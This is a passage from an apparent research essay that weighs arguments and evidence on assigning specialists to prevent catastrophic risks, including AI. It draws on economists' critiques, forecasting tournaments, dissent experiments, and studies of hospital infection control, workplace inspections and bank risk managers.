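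Deutsch made the argument about prediction in a 2011 talk to a student society in Oxford. In *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a LessWrong discussion of the talk, a reader replied that Deutsch's distinction seemed to require dice to have some property that suits them to probabilities and that people lack. The reader thought there was no such property, and that probability is what someone uses when reasoning from incomplete information. If so, a person can reasonably put odds on an engineered pandemic without knowing what biologists will discover. Those odds will be rough, but a decision to ignore the danger also relies on a rough judgment.

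Deutsch's premise that nobody can predict new knowledge also implies that nobody can predict that a remedy will arrive before the disaster. He has written that virtually every civilisation destroyed by a catastrophe could have avoided it with a little more knowledge, for example of farming or warfare, and he may well be right. But other civilisations survived to acquire that knowledge, and after a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to do so.

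Martin Rees of the Cambridge centre debated Deutsch in *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015), where he is optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics. A government can know how to prevent a disaster and still not do it, and learning more physics will not fix that. Deutsch could answer that knowing how to run a good government is knowledge too, but people would still need to acquire it in time.

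### What Collison and Cowen object to

A contributor to *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, a 2021 online discussion, said that supporters of progress think the feared risks either aren't real or can't be reduced much except by encouraging innovation in general. Patrick Collison, who with Tyler Cowen popularised the study of progress as its own field, holds a milder view.

The writer Jason Crawford asked Collison about effective altruism, the movement that funds much of the work on existential risk. Collison compared it to a new kind of metal detector that is very good at finding some metals other detectors miss. He was glad somebody had invented it, but he wanted a diversity of detectors. He said an effective altruist would probably not have recommended writing David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which turned out to be very valuable.

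He said the people who study existential risk had introduced a good line of thinking that society should take seriously, and he praised Toby Ord's book on the subject. But he suspected that people could mitigate most of these risks fairly effectively without redirecting large parts of society. He thought too little progress was a more common problem than too much, and he worried about it four or five times as much.

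Few risk specialists would reject much of this. Even several thousand of them would be a tiny fraction of the world's workforce, so a person could share Collison's suspicion and still want to hire many more. He also gave no reason for thinking the risks would be cheap to reduce, and even if they are, somebody still has to do the work of reducing them.

Crawford doubts whether the work can succeed. He supports particular measures such as safer laboratories but objects to what he sees as a general fear of progress. In an online debate he argued that raising economic growth by a point or two a year is a more promising project than preventing an AI catastrophe, because economists have history and data to draw on and can correct their mistakes. Another participant replied that nobody can run an experiment on the whole world economy, whereas researchers can test a safety proposal on existing AI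 systems within hours or weeks. Economists and safety researchers both have to rely on substitutes for the outcomes they care about. Economists do have the advantage of a long historical record, but it doesn't show that extra work on growth is worth more than extra work on AI safety.

Cowen seems to have been harsher in a conversation with the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who wrote it up in 2014. According to Beckstead's paraphrase, Cowen thought that people doing philosophical work to reduce existential risk were largely wasting their time. It seemed to him ineffective posturing, though it might be good publicity for something that would prove useful later. He wouldn't necessarily have advised them to do something else, because people can only get so far on subjects that don't interest them. His complaint was about philosophy and may not extend to people who track asteroids or inspect laboratories.

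In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), an episode of Cowen's podcast, Cowen agreed that three questions deserve much more attention: how to raise economic growth, how to deal with environmental problems and how to make civilisation more stable. He also shares the starting premise of most advocates of work on existential risk, that people's well-being matters equally whenever they live, but he disagrees with them about how long the future will be. He thought the most likely outcome was a population of about ten billion lasting for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. In a talk at Stanford, he guessed that advanced civilisation had another 600 or 700 years.

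On that guess, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds six or seven years of civilisation in expectation. If the future would otherwise last a million years, it adds 10,000. An extra percentage point of annual growth makes people 2.7 times richer after a century, so the case for prioritising growth is stronger if the future is short.

But 600 or 700 years is a bleak forecast. If the annual risk is constant and civilisation lasts 650 years on average, the risk is about 0.15% a year, or one in seven per century, which is close to Ord's one in six for existential risk. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Cowen was talking about the end of advanced civilisation, which need not mean extinction or even permanent collapse. Still, he seems to expect about as much trouble as Ord, one of the field's leading pessimists, but he doubts that anyone can do much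 about it.

### What richer people would pay for safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell examine whether economic growth makes humanity safer even when new technology is dangerous. They model a society whose technology raises both its potential output and the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The society can reduce the danger by giving up some of that output, for example by paying for safeguards or leaving a profitable but dangerous technology unused.

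A poor society gives up no output for safety, because hungry people value extra consumption highly and their technology can't yet do much damage. The risk therefore rises as technology improves. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Eventually they start giving up some of their potential output for safety, and the share grows with each advance in technology. If the safeguards are effective enough, the annual risk peaks and then falls, even though the technology keeps getting more dangerous. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

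In a simple illustrative version, let *A* be the level of technology and *x* the fraction of potential output that people keep, so consumption is *Ax*. Suppose the annual risk is proportional to *Ax*<sup>2</sup>, and the value of an extra unit of consumption is 1/(*Ax*)<sup>2</sup>. If people lower *x* slightly, the consumption they lose is worth an amount proportional to 1/(*Ax*<sup>2</sup>). The added safety is worth an amount proportional to *Ax* if we treat the value of surviving as fixed. People should keep lowering *x* until the loss equals the gain. With suitable units, this gives *x*<sup>3</sup> = 1/*A*<sup>2</sup> for any *A* above 1. Below that level, they should give up no consumption for safety.

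| Technology | Output given up for safety | Consumption | Annual risk (peak = 1) | Annual risk if people gave up nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | none | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 75% | 2 | 1/2 | 8 |
| 64 | 94% | 4 | 1/4 | 64 |

When technology improves eightfold from its level at the peak, people give up three quarters of what they could produce. They still consume twice as much as they did at the peak, and face half the risk. If they gave up nothing, the risk would be sixteen times as high.

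In the model, the fall in risk comes entirely from resources that people direct to safety. Growth makes people willing to commit these resources, but they also need to know which technologies are dangerous and which safeguards work. Because the model assumes they have this knowledge, it doesn't favour general mechanisms over specialists. A society about to give up three quarters of its potential output for safety would probably want expert advice on how to use those resources.

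Aschenbrenner and Trammell also argue that faster growth can reduce risk even if nobody spends more on safety. If the danger depends on the level of technology, a society that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous level. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a stage that lasts a century carries a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, and one that lasts fifty years carries a 4.9% chance. They accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy is bad enough or if rapid change is itself dangerous. American spending on ordinary disasters has heavily favoured relief over preparedness, which gives some reason to worry about policy.

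In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy considered what would happen if science paused for a year. People would lose a year's worth of improvement in health and income, but malicious people would take longer to acquire the means to engineer a pandemic. He took his probabilities from a forecasting tournament that included subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events.

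Clancy found that the returns to science were strongly positive if he set aside the remote possibility that such a pandemic would end civilisation. Once he included it, the answer depended on how much he valued the distant future and on whose forecasts he used, because the experts and the superforecasters disagreed widely about extinction. This makes it hard to settle the argument by pointing to the benefits of growth. Whether faster science is worth having depends on the probability of a rare catastrophe, which is one of the things risk specialists try to estimate.

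The two models also have different implications for the speed of progress. In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model, faster progress shortens the dangerous period because society becomes rich and safe sooner. If the dangerous period lasted equally long at any rate of scientific progress, reaching it earlier would only add dangerous years.

### Errors that nobody survives

The technology that causes an accident once in 1,000 uses also illustrates Bostrom's objection to trial and error, which is that an error may leave nobody to learn from it. If each accident kills ten people, 5,000 trials have a 99.3% chance of revealing the hazard, with a tolerable loss of life. If an accident kills everyone, those trials have the same chance of ending humanity.

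On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Ord described existential catastrophes as events from which there is "no way back". Humanity would have to get through its entire future without one. His host added that even a small constant risk makes death nearly certain if people accept it for long enough. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000.

Wildavsky's exception for large-scale harm allows for this reply. A critic can still argue that most dangers cause smaller accidents before a large one, and that those accidents provide the warning. Doctors have learned a great deal from ordinary epidemics about how a worse one might spread. Small accidents are less informative if the large disaster works differently, for example because someone designed a virus to evade the measures that stopped earlier ones.

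Cowen himself worries about a danger that growth could create. In *Michael Nielsen on Collaboration, Quantum Computing, and Civilization's Fragility*, another episode of his podcast, he asked the physicist Michael Nielsen how cheap a city-destroying weapon would have to become before the world was in serious trouble. Cowen thought that at $50,000 "we're done for". Nielsen pointed to the controls on nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Cowen replied that they would fail once the cost was low. Technical progress is what would make such weapons cheap, although wealth might also pay for better defences against them.

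Humanity's long survival, which reassures some people, is better evidence about natural risks than about nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Our species is about 300,000 years old. If nature had posed an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 every year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in ten trillion. The natural risk must therefore be much lower, unless our history looks misleadingly safe because only survivors can observe it. But people have lived with nuclear weapons for only about eighty years, and eighty years without a catastrophe are little more informative than fifty. The record for engineered viruses is even shorter.

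General mechanisms are also hard to separate from specialists, because so many specialists work within them. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Four days later, in *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) wrote to *American Scientist* to defend his thesis that taking no risks is the highest risk of all. He thought the accident showed only that risk is part of life.

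Later events partly support him, since the accident caused no known deaths and the industry learned from it. But it learned partly by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year, whose staff inspect plants and share the lessons of small failures before they become large ones. If we credit the improvement to trial and error, we have to count their work as part of that process. The critics can fairly answer that the inspectors had actual plants and an actual accident to study, which is very different from thinking about a catastrophe that has never happened.

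### Hanson on when to start

Robin Hanson bases his case mainly on that difference. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he accepts that AI will eventually deserve a great deal of effort, but he objects to starting long before anyone knows what the systems will look like or how people will use them. Much of his argument also applies to other distant technologies.

He asks his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of solving nuclear war or social media addiction. Those people would have had no idea where to begin, and building a field of experts would have been absurd. Engineers do analyse accidents that never happen, but they work from a particular design. They can go through the plans for a nuclear plant and ask what would happen if a given pipe burst or strut broke. An abstract description of a future machine doesn't have the detail needed for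 this kind of analysis.

People who wait can also invest their money and have more to spend once they understand the problem. At a real return of 5% a year, a dollar invested for a century becomes about $130. Over five years it becomes only $1.28, so this argument depends heavily on how far off the danger is.

Hanson's opponents have a good reply if AI could arrive suddenly. He concedes that if a single breakthrough would produce it, and the average wait for that breakthrough is 200 years, the chance of it arriving is 0.5% next year and about 10% over the next twenty years. That would justify starting now. But he thinks progress usually comes from many small improvements. If AI needed a hundred equal steps averaging two years each, the average wait would again be 200 years, but the chance of finishing within twenty years would be practically zero. His evidence is that the most-cited papers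 in every academic field account for a fairly small share of all citations, and that inventions such as the locomotive improved mostly gradually.

Hanson still wanted some specialists, because somebody has to keep asking whether the time has come, and they can't ask it well without working on the problem a little. He thought a hundred people would probably be enough, and perhaps ten. He was less troubled by the number of researchers than by how much attention AI took up among the few people who think seriously about the future. He wanted them to explore many possible futures, roughly in proportion to how likely each one is, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. He also feared that early alarms would make people less willing to listen later.

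Allocating attention by probability is a sensible starting point when nobody knows much about any of the possibilities. It can go wrong when likely futures need little help and a few people could make an unlikely one much safer. Hanson allows for this, but he thinks researchers have to explore a possibility at some length before they can tell how much they could do about it. That is a reason to fund some exploration.

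Hanson's argument against early work on AI depends on human-level AI being far off. In 2019 he thought it was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Bergal (2019), one of his two interviewers, thought this explained much of his disagreement with people worried about AI, since AI researchers typically gave estimates nearer 50 years. Hanson distrusted those estimates and preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own subfield had come in twenty years. Their answers suggested slow progress.

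That forecast of at least a century is very hard to defend in late 2026. General-purpose AI systems now write software, solve research-level mathematics problems and work for hours with little supervision. Hanson told his interviewers that much depended on whether existing machine-learning methods could do almost everything if made big enough. Developers have since made them far bigger, and the same basic methods have worked on a much wider range of tasks than he expected. Nobody has yet shown that they will be enough for human-level AI, and some experts still think it is decades away.

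Under Hanson's rule about concrete designs, there is also now a good case for much of the work he thought premature. Researchers can test actual advanced AI systems and study how they fail, instead of having to imagine what such systems might look like. Hanson said in 2019 that he had no objection to work on the safety of existing techniques if those techniques were likely to lead to human-level AI within twenty years. He could still be right that most of what people wrote before advanced AI systems existed was of little use.

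## Experiments: whether assigned dissenters and risk specialists judge better

The theoretical case for risk specialists rests on the assumptions that people without the job tend to neglect unlikely dangers, and that people with the job judge them at least as well as anyone else. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested parts of both assumptions. Unlike a historical case, an experiment can change one thing, such as whether a dissenter is sincere, and hold the rest constant. But participants usually imagine the danger, or work on problems much more ordinary than human extinction.

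### Who speaks up about an unlikely danger

Suppose an expert thinks a disaster has a 5% chance of happening. If she warns people, anyone who judges her by the outcome will call it a false alarm 19 times out of 20. If she keeps quiet, she risks blame only in the one case out of 20 when the disaster happens. An expert who cared only about avoiding blame would therefore speak up only if the blame for silence before a disaster were more than 19 times the blame for a false alarm. For a disaster with a 1% chance, it would have to be more than 99 times.

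*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants on whether this kind of worry holds people back. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risk who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous new virus would appear within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions, but if the virus never appeared, the money would be wasted. Even if the virus killed only one million people, the vaccine's expected benefit would be fifty times its cost, valuing each death prevented at $10 million.

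The researchers told half the participants that their names would be public and the other half that they would stay anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group, while worry about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90. The public group was more worried about blame and less willing to warn, but the difference in willingness was only about a ninth of the scale, and the public group's average was still above the midpoint.

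Another study kept the expected harm almost the same and varied the odds. In it, 539 Americans imagined either a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people or one with a 99% chance of killing a million. They rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to make their warning anonymous. The average rating was 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one. When 381 Chinese participants answered the same questions, they were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases.

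People with relevant jobs gave similar answers. In the United States, 498 elected local officials had a stronger wish to publish a warning anonymously when it was about a 1% chance of losing $100 million in revenue than when it was about a 99% chance of losing $1 million. Caviola and colleagues also asked 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences about two dangers from AI that were equally important to prepare for. The researchers worried more about criticism for raising the severe but unlikely danger (3.56) than the moderate but likely one (2.96). They may be right to worry, because even judges and lawyers rated a warning as less justified when the danger didn't materialise.

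Participants were less reluctant to warn when others had already done so, or when there was objective evidence, such as an asteroid visible in the sky. People who warned of a disaster that never came also attracted less blame if they had said at the time that it was unlikely. In a simulation, a few people who were unusually confident, or unusually careless of their reputations, set off a cascade of warnings by making it safer for others to join them. Anonymity raised participants' average willingness to warn, but only to 5.25 out of 7. Something besides the fear of being identified must have held people back, perhaps doubt about spending $10 billion on a virus that would probably never arrive.

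None of the studies compared participants who were given a duty to warn with participants who weren't, so they don't show whether making it somebody's job would help. Expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough, since participants in the virus study imagined themselves as experts and the AI researchers were experts. Caviola and colleagues suggest that institutions could regularly require experts to report every danger they see, including speculative ones. Experts would then be warning because they were asked to, and might escape some of the blame. That seems sensible but could overcorrect, since an official whose employer blames her only for the disasters she missed has a strong incentive to warn too often.

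The scenarios also include the probability, which people usually disagree about when a danger has no precedent. When the public blames someone for a false alarm, it may be judging by the outcome, as the studies suggest, or it may reasonably suspect that the 5% was a poor estimate.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Speaking up helps only if it improves the group's decision. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they privately think of it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, writing in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), traces the role to 1587, when the Catholic Church began using a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983, but organisations still use the technique to stop groups from agreeing too soon.

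The best-known evidence for using a devil's advocate is Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier experiments. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. In a typical experiment, everyone receives an expert's recommendation on a business decision, and some also receive a critique of it. The experimenters can tell a good answer from a bad one because they designed the problem, but nobody can check answers this way for a catastrophe that has never happened.

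De Dreu and Weingart's own meta-analysis of teams working together over time is less encouraging. Teams that disagreed more about their tasks tended to perform worse. Failing probably makes teams argue more, so the correlation doesn't prove that arguing hurt their performance. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a benefit found in a short exercise would last among people who work together every day.

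Some experiments on group decisions also make it hard to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of knowledge. Psychologists divided the relevant facts among the members but gave the lone dissenter all of them. If such a group decides well, the only reason may be that one member knew more. A risk specialist could be useful for that reason even if the role of dissenter had no effect.

Nemeth thinks the dissenter's sincerity is what matters. In an experiment she began with three graduate students in 1998, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury claim by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, and everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. The messages each participant received from the other three were scripted. In some scripts, all three agreed with the participant. In others, one of the three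 argued for a large award, and the same arguments were presented either as a sincere opinion or as a response to the experimenter's request for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most ideas of their own and considered both sides. A devil's advocate is meant to make people question their views, but participants who had faced one mostly thought of further reasons why they had been right.

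In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether a devil's advocate helps more when the group knows the advocate's real view. Participants discussed a management problem over eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same comments in every condition. In three conditions the experimenter assigned the accomplice to play devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know the accomplice's real view, knew that it was the opposite of the assigned one, or knew that it was the same. Participants who had instead faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions afterward than those in any of these three groups, which didn't differ from one another. Assigning the role removed the benefit even when the group knew that the advocate believed the argument. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone playing a part because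 they can't hope to change that person's mind.

These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because a devil's advocate can be better than no criticism and still be worse than a colleague who truly disagrees. The studies also measured different things. Nemeth and her colleagues counted thoughts and rated solutions, while Schwenk's meta-analysis concerned the quality of judgments, which can be poor even when a group has many original ideas.

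Most risk specialists presumably believe their own warnings, and many took the job because of them. The closest match in the experiment is the advocate who was known to agree with the assigned position. The result for that version is discouraging because it suggests that listeners may discount a warning from someone whose job requires it. But the experimenter assigned the role for a single discussion, and listeners may react differently to a specialist hired for views she has held for years. Nemeth also argues that sincere dissent improves other people's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. If so, a specialist could help a ministry prepare better even if she is wrong about which disaster is coming, though her employer could not easily notice the benefit.

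### The Israeli devil's advocates

Israeli military intelligence has had such a role for half a century. It set up an internal review department after failing to foresee the attack that began the Yom Kippur War in October 1973. David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza wrote a 2023 book about the department, drawing on internal documents, some still classified. *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), a review of the book published by INSS, an Israeli security institute, says the department was meant to shake the confidence of analysts in the much larger research division. Those analysts could regard the department's reviewers as nuisances who hadn't read all the material.

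Sternberg and his co-authors found that the department was more effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the person running it. This seems like a serious weakness, since the department's purpose is to tell the head of military intelligence unwelcome things. Attempts to copy it in Israel's other intelligence agencies, Mossad and Shin Bet, were less successful.

In September 2023 the head of the IDF's devil's advocate unit repeatedly raised the possibility of an attack by Hamas, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn of possible Hamas attack*. He made his case in writing on 21 and 26 September, and he said that both notes had gone to decision-makers throughout the army and the government. He repeated it in a speech on the 26th and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence on the 27th. Hamas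 attacked on 7 October and caught the army by surprise.

The specialist's warning doesn't by itself show good judgment, because a department that exists to dispute official assessments will often have disputed the one that failed. He may still have done his job and been ignored. Suppose official assessments are wrong one time in twenty and the reviewers object to all of them. They will have warned before every surprise, but 19 out of 20 of their objections will have been mistaken. To know whether they judged well, we would need to know how often they objected when the official view was right as well as when it was wrong, and no such count seems to be public.

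Sternberg and his co-authors wouldn't accept that test. In their view, the department succeeds if it makes analysts expose their assumptions and compete over how to interpret the evidence, even if its own assessments turn out to be wrong. That is close to Nemeth's view of dissent. This standard also makes success very hard to check, because the department could meet it while the country suffered a surprise attack.

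The United States might have provided a comparison, because William Colby, who headed the CIA in 1973, proposed a similar mechanism after the same war. Marchio, in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, found that the proposal never led to a decision to create one, although its lessons informed later efforts such as the Red Cell, a team set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to challenge mainstream analysis. Even with such a mechanism in both countries, their enemies were so different that comparing them would have made a poor experiment. Both countries were also used to enemies who attack, so neither tells us much about a danger that no intelligence service has seen.

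### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

The most direct attempt to compare risk specialists with other good judges was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were experts, many of them on a particular danger such as AI or nuclear war. The others were superforecasters, most of whom had no special knowledge of catastrophic risks.

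*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month process with four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked with others from their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. The organisers paid for accuracy and for written reasons that helped others forecast better.

It is difficult to pay forecasters for accuracy when the question is whether humanity will survive until 2100, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded participants who correctly predicted what other forecasters would say. This gives people a reason to think hard and to understand their opponents, but it doesn't reward being right about extinction. A whole group could do well while sharing the same mistake.

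The table gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100 from *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023). A catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors. In the rows for particular dangers, the experts are specialists in that danger.

| Danger | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
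|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |

The groups' estimates differed by a factor of about two for the chance of some catastrophe and by a factor of six for extinction. For engineered pathogens, they differed by a factor of about four for catastrophe and a hundred for extinction. Disagreement seems to grow as outcomes become less like anything that has happened before, and those are the outcomes on which a government would most want to know whom to believe. Among single causes of extinction, AI produced the largest difference in percentage points.

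According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute skill at prediction, and the two groups would end up near the same answer. After months of debate and millions of words, their answers had barely moved. Karger and his co-authors call this the most puzzling scientific result of the tournament, because participants had an incentive to persuade one another.

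The experts and the superforecasters can each explain the other's stubbornness. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to become experts on the subject, so the experts' high estimates may be why they entered the field. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where it usually works to assume that the near future will resemble the recent past, and that habit could fail badly on an unprecedented danger. The tournament can't separate these explanations, because people weren't randomly assigned to become experts.

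The institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 people who held sharply different views, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried participants, all experts, ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, ended at 0.12%. Both sides looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers ought to change their minds. Even one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

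The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, for instance through a collapse in population or well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. So much of the disagreement may be about how soon the danger will arrive, as it is with Robin Hanson. A sceptic who thinks serious trouble will eventually come has some reason to want specialists, if only later.

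### What the short-run scores show

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, which had early deadlines and now have known outcomes. They concern bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. There was no clear link between how accurate people were on these questions and how worried they were about the long run.

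The exception to this tie was AI, where both groups underestimated the rate of progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems achieved by mid-2025.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
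| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results probably reflect one surprise, that AI improved faster than most people expected. If we treat them as a single result and use the averages, 24.6% and 9.7%, the evidence favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1. Someone who had trusted the groups equally on the speed of AI should now lean towards the experts by about 72% to 28%. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give about 65 to 1, but that would require the four results to be independent.

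The experts' advantage in forecasting AI progress counts in their favor, particularly if the dispute is largely about timing. The superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk rested partly on near-term predictions that have turned out to be wrong. However, the experts could be right about how fast AI will improve and still be far too pessimistic about whether it will kill anyone. Their advantage on AI progress also doesn't help resolve the hundredfold gap over engineered pathogens.

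Waiting for the long-run questions to resolve won't help much, because humanity would probably survive to 2100 whether the risk of extinction was 6% or 1%.

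## Organisations: what happened when hospitals, banks and employers assigned people to prevent harm

Hospital infections, bank losses and workplace injuries happen often enough that researchers can check whether they became rarer after someone was assigned to prevent them. Nobody can do this for human extinction. Most of the results favour assigning such people, but one study of banks is evidence against it, and the space shuttle programme illustrates how little safety staff may achieve when they depend on the people they are supposed to check.

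### Infection-control nurses in American hospitals

In the mid-1970s, patients caught about two million infections a year in American hospitals. Some hospitals had hired nurses to track these infections and persuade colleagues to prevent them, while others had done little. The Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control, or SENIC, examined whether such programmes worked ("nosocomial" means caught in hospital). Its researchers randomly sampled 338 hospitals and estimated infection rates from the charts of about 339,000 patients admitted in 1970 or 1975–76.

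*The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections* (Haley, Culver and colleagues, 1985) found that the most effective programmes cut infections by 32%. These programmes had organised surveillance and control, a trained physician in charge, one infection-control nurse for every 250 beds, and a system for telling surgeons their patients' infection rates. Few hospitals had all of this, so Haley and colleagues estimated that hospitals nationwide were preventing only 6% of their infections and could prevent another 26%.

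In hospitals without an effective programme, the infection rate rose by 18% between 1970 and 1976. A hospital's rate would probably have risen without the nurses, so a hospital that compared only its own rates before and after hiring them could have underestimated their benefit.

The main weakness of the study is that hospitals chose their own programmes. Haley and colleagues adjusted for measured differences between hospitals and between patients, and looking at changes over time removes differences that stayed constant. But a hospital that hired infection-control nurses in the early 1970s may have been improving in other ways at the same time, and the estimated effect of the programme would include those improvements. *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program* also raises the possibility that a programme might change what staff write in the charts. More careful records would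 probably reveal more infections and make a good programme look worse than it was. Even if the 32% is right, it is the effect of the whole programme, so we can't tell from it what the nurses would have achieved without the physician or the reports to surgeons.

Much of the nurses' job was getting hospital staff to do what was already known to prevent infection. According to *Nosocomial infection update* (1998), Ignaz Semmelweis had demonstrated the importance of clean hands in the 1840s. *The usefulness of a conceptual model* describes interviews in which the SENIC researchers found large gaps between what hospital staff should have been doing and what they did.

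Hospitals were slow to copy the best programmes, although they had a financial reason to. The CDC, the federal public-health agency, put the national cost of infection control at $243 million a year in 1985 dollars and the cost of the infections at about $4 billion. A programme would pay for itself by preventing 6% of infections, and one that prevented 32% would save about five times its cost. Yet according to *Update from the SENIC project* (1985), hospitals were preventing only 9% of infections, up from 6%. Only 13% of hospitals told individual surgeons their infection rates, down from 19%.

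This counts against critics who expect ordinary institutions to find good protection and copy it. Hospital infections are common, and a competent hospital can count them. If hospitals were that slow to prevent something they could see, they would probably be even slower to prevent a danger that has never occurred. In the critics' defence, the evidence was new in 1985, and so was the payment system that made hospitals bear most of the cost of infections.

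### Inspections by lottery

California's workplace safety agency picked some employers at random for inspection, so employers could not choose whether to be inspected. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs.

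The researchers also found no effect on the businesses' employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or survival. With a sample of only about 800 workplaces, they could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that Wildavsky's warning about expensive precautions doesn't apply here.

Random selection deals with the problem in the hospital study, but others remain. The injury data came from the workers' compensation system, according to HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs*, and a worker can be hurt without making a claim. If inspections made workers more or less willing to claim, the injury count would change even if the workplace were no safer. The firms each had a single plant, according to Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), so the result may not hold for large companies.

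The same researchers later studied a federal programme that aimed its inspections at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* covers 13,251 workplaces that entered the programme's inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Being picked reduced serious injuries by 3% over the year of the inspection and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the workplaces picked, and among those the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on safety.

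These estimates may be slightly low, because in the three years after the lottery inspectors also visited about a quarter of the establishments that had lost it. Still, the larger trial found a much smaller effect than the Californian one. Part of the difference may come from counting only injuries that kept people off work, but it would be unwise to rely on the 9% figure.

The federal result was also not quite statistically significant. If there were no real effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. If 0.8 injuries is 4% of the total, a typical establishment had about 20 serious injuries over the four years, and the whole sample had roughly a quarter of a million. Even with that many injuries and random selection, the researchers couldn't be sure that a 3% reduction was real.

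### Risk managers in banks

Banks are a closer comparison for catastrophic risk than hospitals or factories, because a bank can take dangerous positions and report good profits for years before a crisis exposes the danger.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk managers were, using data collected by hand on how each company organised its risk management. Companies with high scores in 2006, just before the financial crisis, had less exposure to private mortgage-backed securities, traded less in off-balance-sheet derivatives, and had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. In the 2013 version, which covers 1995 to 2010, high-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis, and lower tail risk, meaning less exposure to rare but very large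 losses.

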